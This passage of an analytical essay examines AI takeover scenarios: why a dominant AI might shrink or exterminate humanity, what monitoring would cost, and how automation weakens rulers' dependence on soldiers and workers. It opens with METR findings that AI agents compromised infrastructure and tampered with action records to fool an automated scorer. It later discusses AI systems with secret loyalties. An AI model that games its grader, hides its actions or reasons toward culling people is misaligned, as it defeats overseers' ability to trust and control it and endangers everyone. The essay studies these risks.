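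None of this shows that the agents wanted stability. They wanted a result within days, and METR describes no attempt to keep anything in place for longer. At least a fifth of them showed an interest in tampering with records of their actions. In every case METR saw, their stated reason was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, so this interest need not reflect a wish to escape human control.

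METR's investigation was incomplete. The investigators had to rely on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. They couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report says so. The investigation covered only events up to 13 July, and OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its infrastructure after that date.

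## Why an AI might keep only a small human population

An AI trying to maintain some condition, such as a world without engineered pandemics, might seem to have a reason to want fewer people, since each person adds a little to the risk. Hardly anyone has argued for this at length. Writers on AI takeover mostly discuss whether any humans would survive, and rarely how many.

The fullest version of this argument is in *Living with AGI*, an EA Forum essay by the pseudonymous author funnyfranco (2025). The author expects a superintelligent AI with a single task to wipe humanity out, but looks for a realistic exception. The AI might keep some people as caretakers, in case a disaster disabled its machines but left human brains working. It wouldn't need many, and a small population would use fewer resources and be less likely to rebel. The AI could also condition a small group so thoroughly that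 it could predict their behavior.

The AI would also want its caretakers to be happy, because comfortable people who are afraid of losing their comforts have little reason to revolt. According to funnyfranco, this would work better than force or than genetic changes meant to make people obedient, which might have unpredictable effects. Within a few generations, people would no longer imagine any other life. The weak point is that the AI would have to limit births, which people might never stop resenting. It could offer artificial reproduction, or permission to have a child as a reward. If this failed, it would have to accept the risk of revolt or get rid of the people.

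The author doesn't believe the essay's premise, calls the essay highly speculative, and agrees with any reader who finds it "a little weak". The essay has at least one internal problem, which is that the caretakers are there to improvise when the machines fail, but people raised never to want anything different might be bad at improvising. But the claim about risk doesn't depend on caretakers, and a simple model makes it more precise.

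### Risk per person

Suppose that each of N people has the same independent chance p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in 100 billion and N is 8 billion, the yearly risk of a disaster is 7.7%, and the chance of getting through a century without one is about 1 in 3,000. With 800 million people, the yearly risk is 0.8% and the chance of a safe century is 45%.

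Nobody has measured p, the chance that any one person causes such a disaster in a given year. It must have been far lower than one in 100 billion so far, because at that level the risk would be 7.7% a year and a disaster would happen about every 13 years. But technology could raise p, and Bostrom's case for mass surveillance rests on the same fear. An AI with a very long horizon would find even small values of p troubling. If p is one in 100 billion and the AI can't change it, the world can hold only about 69,000 people and still have an even chance of going a million years without a disaster.

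The AI's reason to remove people therefore depends heavily on whether it can change p. When p is tiny, the risk depends almost entirely on the product Np, so monitoring that makes each person ten times less likely to cause a disaster reduces the risk as much as removing 90% of people. Better monitoring also leaves the AI less to gain from removing anyone. If monitoring cut p by a factor of 1,000, the yearly risk from 8 billion people would fall from 7.7% to 0.008%, and removing 90% of them would then lower it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Only an agent that adds up future years without limit would still care much about removing them, because doing so would raise the average wait for a disaster from 12,500 years to 125,000.

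Taken literally, the model implies that the AI should keep no people at all, because the risk is lowest when N is zero. To get a small population, we have to add something the AI wants from humans that a few of them can supply almost as well as billions. For example, it might want backup labour, be scientifically curious about humans, or prefer that the species continue. Suppose each doubling of the population is worth as much to the AI as cutting the yearly risk of disaster by one in a million. It would then add people until one more would bring more risk than benefit. If p is one in 100 billion, it stops at about 144,000 people. If monitoring cuts p by a factor of 1,000, it stops at about 144 million, and with a factor of 100,000 it stops at about 14 billion, more than are alive today.

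An AI that cares about each person separately has a reason to keep everybody or nobody, because each person is worth the same to it and brings the same risk. We should expect a small population only from an AI that wants humans to exist but doesn't much care how many there are.

### What it would cost to watch everyone

The cost of monitoring grows with the number of people, so an AI that couldn't afford to watch 8 billion people might prefer a smaller population. In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider assigning one loyal human-level AI to watch each person constantly. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100s, a type of GPU, which together probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost $87,600, and watching 8 billion would cost about $700 trillion, roughly six times the world's annual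 output. An AI that spent 1% of world output on monitoring could watch only about 13 million people.

However, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Watching everyone in 2032 would cost $117 trillion at the slow rate, about all of world output, or $2.3 trillion at the fast rate, about 2% of it. For the cost to reach 1% of today's output, the price has to fall about 600-fold from its 2022 level, which takes 11 years at the fast rate and 36 at the slow one. Chips are approaching physical limits, which could delay this, but AGI could speed up hardware research and would probably make the economy that pays for the monitoring much larger. The world also had only enough GPUs to run a few million such models, though manufacturers could make more if there was demand. The three conclude that there will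 by default be far more AI systems than humans, and that constant surveillance of every individual would take up only a small fraction of productive capacity.

Even the 2022 price needn't have been prohibitive, since an AI wouldn't have to watch everyone equally closely. If nearly all of the risk came from the one person in a thousand with the necessary skills and equipment, watching those 8 million people would have cost about $700 billion a year, or 0.6% of world output. A cheap program could monitor everyone else and pass anything suspicious to a more capable model.

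The Forethought paper also considers an institution that replaces the whole population with loyal AI systems. It calls this "wildly beyond the requirements for stability", and it describes one watcher per person as much more than necessary too. According to the paper, a dominant institution has to control access to military force and prevent unauthorised departures into space, and it may have to stop some ideas from spreading. None of these tasks requires a population of a particular size.

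Their verdict depends on the strong assumptions that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can produce as many reliably loyal AI systems as it likes. They are also unsure whether a cyberattack could do worldwide damage when power is so centralised. An AI that is still fighting for control, or that can't trust its own copies, might find surveillance harder.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) is sceptical of monitoring people, even for a superintelligence. He argues that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that taking them apart for materials sounds much easier than reliably detecting and stopping their attempts while they try to subvert the monitoring. A commenter replied that several superintelligent police per human would use few resources compared with keeping the human alive, because they would be copies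 of systems the AI already used everywhere else. This isn't true of 2022 hardware, since eight A100s draw roughly thirty times as much power as a human body. But the AI that Soares describes can dismantle the biosphere and enclose the Sun, so it would presumably have the resources to watch people closely. Its human opponents would also need to take many suspicious steps without being caught once, since building a superintelligence takes time.

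### Which people are dangerous

The model's least realistic assumption is that everyone is equally dangerous. If a few people account for most of the risk, removing 90% of the population at random is an inefficient way to reduce it. The AI would do better to take away those people's equipment. The assumption is even less realistic for the caretakers the AI would keep. When funnyfranco asked ChatGPT whom the AI would select, the answer included obedient and risk-averse people, but also AI engineers, biologists and geneticists, who are unusually well placed to sabotage an AI or design a pathogen. Suppose the AI keeps 10,000 of these experts, and each is 100,000 times as dangerous as the average person was. The yearly risk would then be 1%, so cutting the population by a factor of 800,000 would have cut the risk by a factor of less than eight.

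People also don't act independently, and it's unclear whether this strengthens or weakens the case for a small population. If it takes two conspirators to cause a disaster, removing 90% of the population removes 99% of the possible pairs, so shrinking the population reduces the risk more than the model predicts. But people also stop one another, as when colleagues report a strange order of chemicals or doctors notice an outbreak early. If the AI removes these people too, those who remain become more dangerous.

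Some causes of revolt affect everyone at once. If a whole population has a 0.5% chance each year of rising up together, the yearly risk of revolt is at least 0.5%, whether there are 10,000 people or 8 billion. A small group might even be more prone to this, because if everyone had the same upbringing in the same habitat, whatever breaks one person's conditioning could break everyone's.

Population size may also be a poor measure of the threats an authority faces, since one person with enough computers could run thousands of AI systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in the Forethought report that AI systems that aren't reliably loyal could be harder to watch than humans, because the watcher may not understand what a more capable system is doing. They suggest that a dominant institution might have to ban any AI better than its own. An authority worried about rivals would therefore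 probably get more from controlling computers than from controlling births.

### Getting from eight billion to a few thousand

Limiting births would reduce the population slowly. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and going from 8 billion people to 10,000 would take about 20 generations, or some 500 years. A complete ban on births would be quicker, but the population would still barely change in the first decade, and by then nearly everyone would have a grievance. An AI that fears a disaster within the next few decades would need effective monitoring long before the population had fallen much, and once it had that monitoring, it would have much less reason to keep reducing the population.

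An AI that considers shrinking the human population to reduce the threat from humans should also account for the grievance this would cause. Removing 90% of people lowers the total risk only if the rest become less than ten times as dangerous as they were. People who have watched nine-tenths of humanity disappear, or whom the AI has forbidden to have children, might easily become more dangerous than that.

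In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt allows that killing large numbers of people might help an AI take over, or help it keep power while humans can still threaten it. One commenter thought this was the most plausible route to near-total extinction. The commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage or a competing AI, so it might release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to do without human workers.

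Greenblatt replied that coups are often surprisingly bloodless because avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. An AI that is steadily gaining power has little reason to start killing, since killing makes the outcome less predictable and could provoke a stronger response. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%. Others objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, or foreign buyers for their minerals, and that an AI needs neither. That seems right, but it removes only one reason for restraint, because an AI that hasn't yet won still has to worry about how people will react.

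John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, expects that people who realised the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, and that either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, roughly half of which kill everybody on board, while only a small minority kill around half of the passengers. Levin infers that few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

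The comparison is reasonable when deaths are a side effect of something else. It applies less to an AI that aims to keep a particular number of people, because such an AI could stop when it reached that number. But it suggests that a small population would rarely survive by accident.

### An AI that tolerates no risk

A ruthless optimiser might find even a negligible threat from humans intolerable, as funnyfranco fears, and so keep none of them. But an agent that accepted no risk at all would have no acceptable option, because exterminating humanity and leaving it alone are both risky. A more realistic agent would aim only to minimise its total risk. It would compare the danger from a few closely watched people with the danger of having no human backup if its machines failed. The essay concedes that a superintelligence could almost certainly design a substitute for human caretakers. If it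 could design one that was safer than keeping people, this agent would choose human extinction.

An AI obsessed with risk is thus a poor explanation for a small population, though it would be extremely dangerous. How likely anyone is to build one depends on whether advanced AI would pursue only one goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against expecting this. Humans and other evolved agents have many partly inconsistent values, so when one value favours an extreme solution, the others tend to restrain it. On this view, the inconsistency makes them adaptable, while an AI obsessed with one goal would only ever have a narrow range of uses. The paper adds that chatbots asked about a controversial problem such as climate change typically list several strategies instead of recommending one optimal solution.

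What a chatbot writes is weak evidence of how it would act. The general point is more persuasive, but people who want a permanent guarantee against some disaster might deliberately build a system with few competing values, even if evolution tends not to produce one.

### How many people a takeover would spare

Soares concludes that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill everyone. Besides the threat of a rival superintelligence, he notes that living things contain usable energy and that the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its power. None of these reasons would lead the AI to spare a small population. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* calculates that, at the physical limits of computing, the matter needed to keep one person minimally comfortable for one second could do as much computation as all of today's computers would do in about 3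 billion years. This doesn't explain a small population either. If an AI would not give up that much computation per person to keep a billion people alive, it would not do so for a thousand.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI would be completely indifferent to humans. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter estimated that killing humanity would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it, and that sparing people would slow its expansion by perhaps a month. Humans spend much larger shares of their wealth on things they barely care about (a trillionth of world output is about $100 a year), so even a slight concern for humans could be enough to save them. The commenter still thought that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions, because AIs might be at war with one another, be too weak to win without killing,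 or dislike humans. Soares answered that an AI with a slight concern for something like humans might replace them with an optimised substitute.

An AI might also spare some humans for the sake of trade, if it expects to meet aliens who would pay for humans to be alive. More speculatively, it might reason that distant civilisations it can never contact will treat its interests better if it is the sort of agent that spares people. Soares says one version of this second idea has seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has looked at it closely.

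In the 2023 discussion, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99% of people, with everyone dying in two-thirds of those cases. He later lowered the 50% estimate to about 20%, and gave a 40% chance that more than half of people would die. In his Redwood Research notes, he gives about a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover and expects about half of all people to die on average.

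He starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive fails to protect them, for instance because the AI is impatient or several AIs are racing one another. This gives about a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is enough to protect humans. After allowing for stronger concern, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. A desire to kill people and the violence of the takeover each add about another 4 or 5 percentage points.

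The 85% is the most doubtful step. A commenter at Redwood Research put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Another, in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, argued that an AI with slight concern for humans might not give them even a slight share of its resources. A billionth of all reachable galaxies might still be a whole galaxy, and somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he means concern strong enough for the AI to actually give up that billionth. He thinks this is fairly natural, and points out that even quite utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He and the second commenter seem to disagree about whether an AI would weigh humans against everything else it could have, or set aside a small share for them regardless.

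The size of the surviving population also depends on what exactly the AI cares about. One commenter imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it can use. By killing 8 billion people, it would lose as much value as it could gain from 8 million stars. That is far more than the solar system can offer, so the AI would spare everyone and expand elsewhere. An AI that only wants humanity to continue could achieve this with fewer resources. Greenblatt mentions that AIs that care slightly about people might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and keep them as software, which might take a trillionth of all resources instead of a billionth.

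Concern for living people also doesn't guarantee that there will be many people later. A reply to Soares suggests that AIs trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of existing beings but not want to create humans if there were none. Such an AI would have no reason of its own to want more births. Horses are a partial precedent. Soares notes that their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like having them. People bred fewer horses because they had less use for them, not because they feared them. But humans decide for themselves whether to have children, so an AI would have to override or manipulate them to get the same result, and an AI that respected their wishes wouldn't do that.

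Levin puts the chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, at 29%. He gives 8% to outcomes in which a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to outcomes in which it kills fewer than 1%, including those with no takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. Levin and Greenblatt both call the subject very speculative, and neither gives a separate probability for an AI deliberately keeping a small population, since Levin groups that outcome with extinction and Greenblatt groups it with survival. Greenblatt attributes more than half of the expected deaths to industrial expansion. The cause closest to a preference for fewer people is killing them to make power easier to hold, which he expects mainly from AIs that aren't yet fully in control.

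## How automation changes whom a ruler depends on

Every human ruler has depended on other people, though an AI that had taken over might not. Rulers need people to guard the palace, process paperwork, pay taxes and sometimes shoot at crowds, and any of these people can refuse.

In December 1989, after riots in the town of Timișoara, the government of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest for him to condemn them. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that didn't work he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests then spread across the country and the army stopped using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) rightly presents this as an example of the danger dictators face from the masses, but Ceaușescu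 fell when soldiers stopped obeying him.

Officials can also stall, workers can strike and taxpayers can hide their income, but these refusals work more slowly and may take months to affect the government. A ruler therefore depends on soldiers and officials mainly to survive a crisis, and on workers mainly for revenue. AI could reduce both kinds of dependence, for different reasons.

### The winning coalition and the selectorate

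*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups, S and W. S is the size of the selectorate, which is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine W. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a few hundred generals and officials.

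The number of supporters a leader needs (W) affects what she spends money on. Suppose she has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, she can give them only $10 each, so they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to them. On this theory, democratic leaders provide more public goods because they have too many supporters to bribe, even if they are no kinder than dictators.

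Loyalty is affected by the ratio of W, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, to S, the number of people he could draw them from. A challenger can promise places in his coalition to anyone who deserts the current leader, but once in power he can replace them with people he prefers. If S is 1,000,000 and W is 10,000, a defector has a 1% chance of a lasting place under the next ruler. If W shrinks to 100, the chance is 0.01%. Defecting is then riskier, so the ruler can pay his supporters less and still keep them loyal.

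How much more cheaply? Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, give a condition for a ruler's survival that we can simplify to find out. Suppose the ruler has a fixed yearly revenue R, spends nothing on public goods and pays each supporter z a year. A challenger can offer R/W to each of W people in his first year. After that, a defector has only a W/S chance of receiving z every year. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars now, and a single defection brings the ruler down, supporters stay loyal as long as

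z/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + (W/S) × δz/(1 − δ)

The left side is what a loyal supporter gets, and the right side is what a defector can expect. Rearranging, the ruler has to pay out at least a share (1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S) of all revenue. With δ = 0.9, a selectorate of one million and revenue of $1 billion, this gives:

| Supporters needed | Defector's chance of a lasting place | Share of revenue paid out | Payment to each supporter |
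|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 50% | 18.2% | $364 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10.1% | $10,090 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 10.0% | $1 million |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 10.0% | $100 million |

A ruler pays less for loyalty as W, the number of essential supporters, shrinks, but nearly all of the saving comes early. Going from 10,000 supporters to 100 cuts the total bill by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because a 1% chance of a place among the supporters was already worth very little. The bill falls to zero only when nobody's desertion matters. While anyone is indispensable, it never approaches zero, because a challenger can offer the last essential supporter everything he has.

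A small coalition also spares the ruler from spending on public goods and costs less to watch. At 2022 prices, one AI watcher would cost $87,600 a year. Assigning one to each of 10,000 supporters would cost $876 million a year, most of this ruler's revenue, while doing the same for 100 supporters would cost less than $9 million.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) criticize selectorate theory in *New Data Set*, a study of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They agree that the group whose support a dictator needs is central, but they think the interests it represents and its ability to restrain the dictator matter more than its size. They doubt that most members of a ruling party have any influence over who leads it, so the real selectorate in a one-party state may be far smaller than the party's membership. They also object that the theory treats W and S as fixed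 and so can't explain why regimes change. This objection applies less to the 2008 model, in which leaders and revolutionaries can alter the institutions.

Automation might well change S too. If W falls to 100 but only 200 people remain in a position to choose a ruler, a defector has a 50% chance of a lasting place, and the ruler's bill goes back up to 18%. Needing fewer supporters makes the ruler more secure only if many people could still replace them.

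### How autocrats fall

Svolik collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process such as an election or hereditary succession. Of the 303 leaders whose fate he could establish, regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, or 11%, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20 and foreign intervention removed 16.

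Svolik calls every removal by an insider a coup, even if the army took no part. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis, uses a different dataset and a similarly broad definition. It attributes more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015 to coups.

Revolts have come to account for a larger share of autocrats' exits from office. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, extends Svolik's data to 2012. In the 1960s and 1970s, almost half of the autocrats who lost office did so through a military coup, but in the last decade of the data fewer than 10% did. The share leaving amid a revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War. These percentages aren't comparable with Svolik's 68% and 11%, because the totals also include autocrats who died in office or left through elections or term limits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute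 the change partly to the decline of military regimes, where coups are the usual way of replacing a leader, and partly to social media, which makes protests easier to organise.

Regimes also often outlast their rulers. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that did end gave way to another autocracy. Coercion of some form ended more than 80% of the regimes built around one man that fell, although that figure combines coups with uprisings, insurgencies and invasions. These rulers have good reason to resist, because 69% of leaders who lost power in such regimes faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% in regimes run by a dominant party. A ruler who expects this would probably place a high value on guards who can't change sides.

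### Soldiers and officials who don't refuse

Even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon or overthrow him. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that he could keep power with a much smaller coalition if AI that reliably followed his commands did their work. Drones and robots could suppress a revolt without anyone having to persuade soldiers to fire.

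Automating the army would make a ruler harder to replace, as well as reducing what he must pay for loyalty. In selectorate theory, a challenger wins by drawing away some of the leader's supporters and assembling a winning coalition of his own. If the army consists of machines that obey only the current ruler, a challenger could win over every general in the country and still have no army.

Insiders, uprisings and public pressure account for 267 of Svolik's 303 cases, or 88%. All of these exits depend on somebody deserting the ruler or declining to defend him, though we can't tell how many of them an automated army would have prevented. Such an army would protect a ruler less against foreign armies, and not at all against old age. Svolik's account of dictators who have already escaped their allies' control suggests the same. They tend to stay in power for a long time, and usually lose it for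 reasons other than removal by their allies. Foreign troops brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke.

Insiders could still threaten the ruler by getting control of the machines. A colonel's loyalty would matter less than who can issue commands or change the software, and stealing that access may be easier than winning an army's loyalty.

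MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also depends on what the machines are built to obey. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes military AI trained to be loyal to a head of state instead of to the law as a flawed command structure. If robot soldiers reliably refused illegal orders, a ruler would still have to worry about refusal, perhaps more than with human soldiers, because he couldn't bribe or frighten them. So automation removes the check that soldiers provide only if nobody builds a similar check into the machines. The technology doesn't determine whether anyone will, but a ruler buying an army would clearly prefer machines without one.

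### Revenue without workers

A ruler who no longer needs people to fight for him may still need them to work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write a government's revenue as

R + N × r × f(g)

R is income that doesn't depend on citizens' work, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each person produces, which rises with the public goods g that the government provides. Healthy, educated people who can move around and exchange information produce more, so they pay more tax.

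Suppose schools and clinics cost $500 per worker each year and raise each worker's output by $5,000. With a tax rate of 20%, the government gets back $1,000 for every $500 it spends, so even a ruler who cares only about money should provide them. Now suppose machines do most jobs better, and the same services raise a worker's output by only $1,000. The government then gets back only $200 for every $500. This ruler would close the schools and clinics, even if taxes on AI had made him far richer than before.

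Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the "resource curse" of states that depend on oil revenue. They worry that income from AI, like income from oil, would let a government prosper while its people don't. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about democracies. Democratic governments are supposed to serve their citizens, but they also have a selfish reason to, because healthier and happier people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided most of the government's revenue, much of that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but voters would have less leverage over the government between elections.

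The effect on civil liberties could be worse than the effect on clinics. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly make people more productive but also raise the chance that a rebellion succeeds. A government that relies on taxes loses money when it shuts down the internet to stop a protest, so it has some reason to tolerate the protest. A government with other income loses little by silencing people.

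### The evidence from oil

If the comparison is right, oil states should be less democratic than similar countries without oil. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that they are. He said that governments with oil can tax people lightly, so they face fewer demands for accountability, and that they can spend more on patronage and security forces. The best-known objection came from Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo in 2011. They argued that comparing oil states with other states can mislead because the countries differ in many other ways. When they followed individual countries over long periods, they didn't find that growing dependence on oil generally made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s, so the effect should appear mainly after that.

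Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have a narrower and perhaps more useful finding about how governments respond to the threat of revolution. Governments with income from natural resources or foreign aid tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, whereas those without it tended to provide more public goods and democratise. If that is right, oil makes the most difference when a government is under pressure, which would help explain why a democracy can find oil and remain a democracy, as Norway did.

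Oil is an imperfect guide to AI, however. Oil adds to a government's income without reducing the value of a teacher's or a bricklayer's work, whereas AI could do both. In this respect the comparison probably understates the problem. But governments own most of the world's oil, while private companies own most advanced AI. To get this income, a government would have to tax or seize the companies' profits, and it might come to depend on the companies as it once depended on taxpayers.

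A ruler who no longer needs people's labour might still look after them, since a rich government can do so at little cost. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free healthcare and secure public jobs without needing most of them to work. If AI made a country ten times richer, its ruler could provide everyone with a comfortable life for a small part of the proceeds, and might do so out of mild goodwill or to avoid trouble. But people who depend on a ruler's goodwill have no way to make the ruler keep providing for them.

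### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A ruler could need fewer supporters without needing fewer workers, and could need fewer workers without wanting fewer people. Gaddafi had oil, so he could do without most of his citizens' taxes, but he still needed armed men and fell in 2011 when too few of them would or could protect him. By contrast, a ruler with robot police and an economy of small farms would need hardly any supporters but millions of workers.

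A ruler would want fewer people only if those he doesn't need cost him or frighten him more than he values having them around. Neither selectorate theory nor the evidence on oil implies that they do. The theory concerns how a ruler treats the population, and a ruler with a tiny coalition may simply neglect everyone outside it.

### Whoever runs the machines

One objection is that automation would only replace one set of supporters with another. The ruler would still need people to build the AI, repair it and supply it with chips, and they could refuse too.

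Svolik points out that whatever enables an army to crush a regime's opponents also enables it to turn on the regime, so soldiers can demand concessions once they become indispensable. Egypt's army, for example, controls a group of businesses. In Honduras, the army won complete control of its own budget and leadership when Ramón Villeda Morales came to power in 1957. The engineers who maintain an automated army might similarly ask for money, influence over policy, or limits on how the ruler uses the army.

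The calculation about loyalty supports this objection. A ruler with revenue of $1 billion has to spend about $100 million on loyalty whether he depends on 10,000 officers or one engineer, as long as a rival could profit from winning that engineer over. The engineer could also be the rival. 80,000 Hours describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to work as intended while serving whoever built them. Outsiders might find these systems very hard to detect. A ruler who bought such a system to replace a coalition that could desert him would depend on a system that already served its builder.

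But a strike by engineers would threaten a ruler more slowly than a mutiny by soldiers. A government may fall the same day its soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas if engineers stop work, the machines will probably keep running on their existing software for weeks or months, long enough for the ruler to put down a protest and find new engineers. A ruler can also avoid depending on any one group. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and badly equipped for this reason, and a ruler could split the maintenance of his machines between rival firms. He could go further and have AI do the maintenance too. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is strongest in that case, because the number of indispensable people could reach zero.

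Foreign suppliers may be harder to replace than domestic engineers. A ruler who needs imported chips has to stay on good terms with whoever makes them. This restrains him less once he has a large stock of machines, but they eventually wear out and have to be replaced. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single actor can control them all.

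### When only some of the work is automated

AI will not replace everybody at once, and some jobs may never be automated. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all human occupations would be automated only by 2116. Such similar questions shouldn't have answers 69 years apart, so the survey is a poor guide to dates, but it does suggest that a long period of partial automation is possible.

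While automation is partial, the remaining people's power to restrain a ruler depends on whether they are still essential. If machines do nine-tenths of an army's work but humans still have to approve every strike, those humans can stop a massacre as effectively as the whole army could before. But there would be fewer of them, and a ruler could choose them more carefully and watch them more closely. If the remaining people only do tasks that machines could do somewhat less well, their refusal would only inconvenience the ruler.

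Economic dependence fades more gradually. In the example of schools and clinics, the ruler starts losing money on the services only when automation has cut their effect on workers' output by more than half, from $5,000 to below $2,500. Partial automation could even strengthen some workers' position for a while, because people who can do what machines can't yet do become more valuable.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that strong commercial competition could give everybody access to capable AI, which would narrow the gap between a ruler and his opponents. It also acknowledges that AI could make government more transparent. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz noticed the same ambiguity in social media, which helps protesters find each other but also helps dictators identify them.

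The order in which machines take over jobs may matter a great deal. If they replace workers before soldiers, most people will lose their economic leverage while the army can still refuse to fire on them. If they replace soldiers first, a ruler could ignore public opinion but would still need the public's labour, as slave-owners needed the labour of slaves. 80,000 Hours thinks that entry-level office jobs may be the first to go. In a government, that would mean the jobs of junior officials, whose refusals to cooperate are among those that take effect slowly.

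## Whether a human coalition would want fewer people

A ruling coalition that no longer needs most people would want them gone only if it had some further motive. Most governments have no use for sparrows and ignore them, but China's government tried to exterminate them in 1958 because it thought they ate too much grain. Writers have proposed fear of the poor, rivalry, and the cost of keeping people alive as motives for a coalition to want fewer people.

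### Fear of the poor

In *Four Futures* (2011), an essay for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, Peter Frase imagines a world in which machines have made human labour unnecessary. He sorts the possible outcomes by whether resources are abundant or scarce, and by whether people share them equally or an elite controls them. Scarcity combined with hierarchy leads to what he calls "exterminism", a word he borrows from the historian E. P. Thompson. His argument has five premises:

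1. Machines do the work, so the elite no longer needs most people's labour.
2. Energy and resources are too scarce for everyone to live as the rich do now.
3. A small elite controls the machines and the resources.
4. The elite fears that a large, poor and unneeded population will seize its wealth.
5. The elite can't end this danger by paying people off or by hiding from them.
6. Therefore it has a motive to kill them.

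Under capitalism, owners and workers have opposed interests but depend on each other. Once the owners no longer depend on the workers, Frase writes in the later book version (quoted by Szetela), "the poor are merely a danger and an inconvenience".

Premise 5 is doubtful. Frase thinks paying people off leads them to demand more, citing the welfare state at its height, when employers began to fear for their profits and their control of the workplace. But those workers could strike, while people whose labour nobody needs have much less to bargain with, so an elite could more easily refuse their demands.

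He also thinks that walls and private guards would eventually fail. An elite strong enough to win a war against several billion people could presumably defend a border against them too, though it would have to defend the border forever and win the war only once. That difference matters more the further ahead the elite plans, as it does for an AI that wants stability. If the poor have a 0.1% chance of breaking in each year, a ruler with 30 years to live faces a total risk of about 3%, and a war on most of humanity could easily be riskier than that.

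Premise 2 depends on how much automation enriches the world. Giving 8 billion people $10,000 a year each would cost $80 trillion, about 68% of today's world output. If output grew tenfold, it would cost less than 7%. In 2011, Frase hoped that solar panels would be cheaper than existing sources of electricity by 2020, and new solar plants now are in much of the world. But farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and growth doesn't create more land. If the elite wanted the land itself, its wealth would protect everyone else less.

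The essay also contains a reason for the elite to keep people it doesn't need. In the future that combines hierarchy with abundance, Frase expects the rich to defend their position partly because they value status and power over others. They might hire many servants as a mark of rank, even though machines could do the work.

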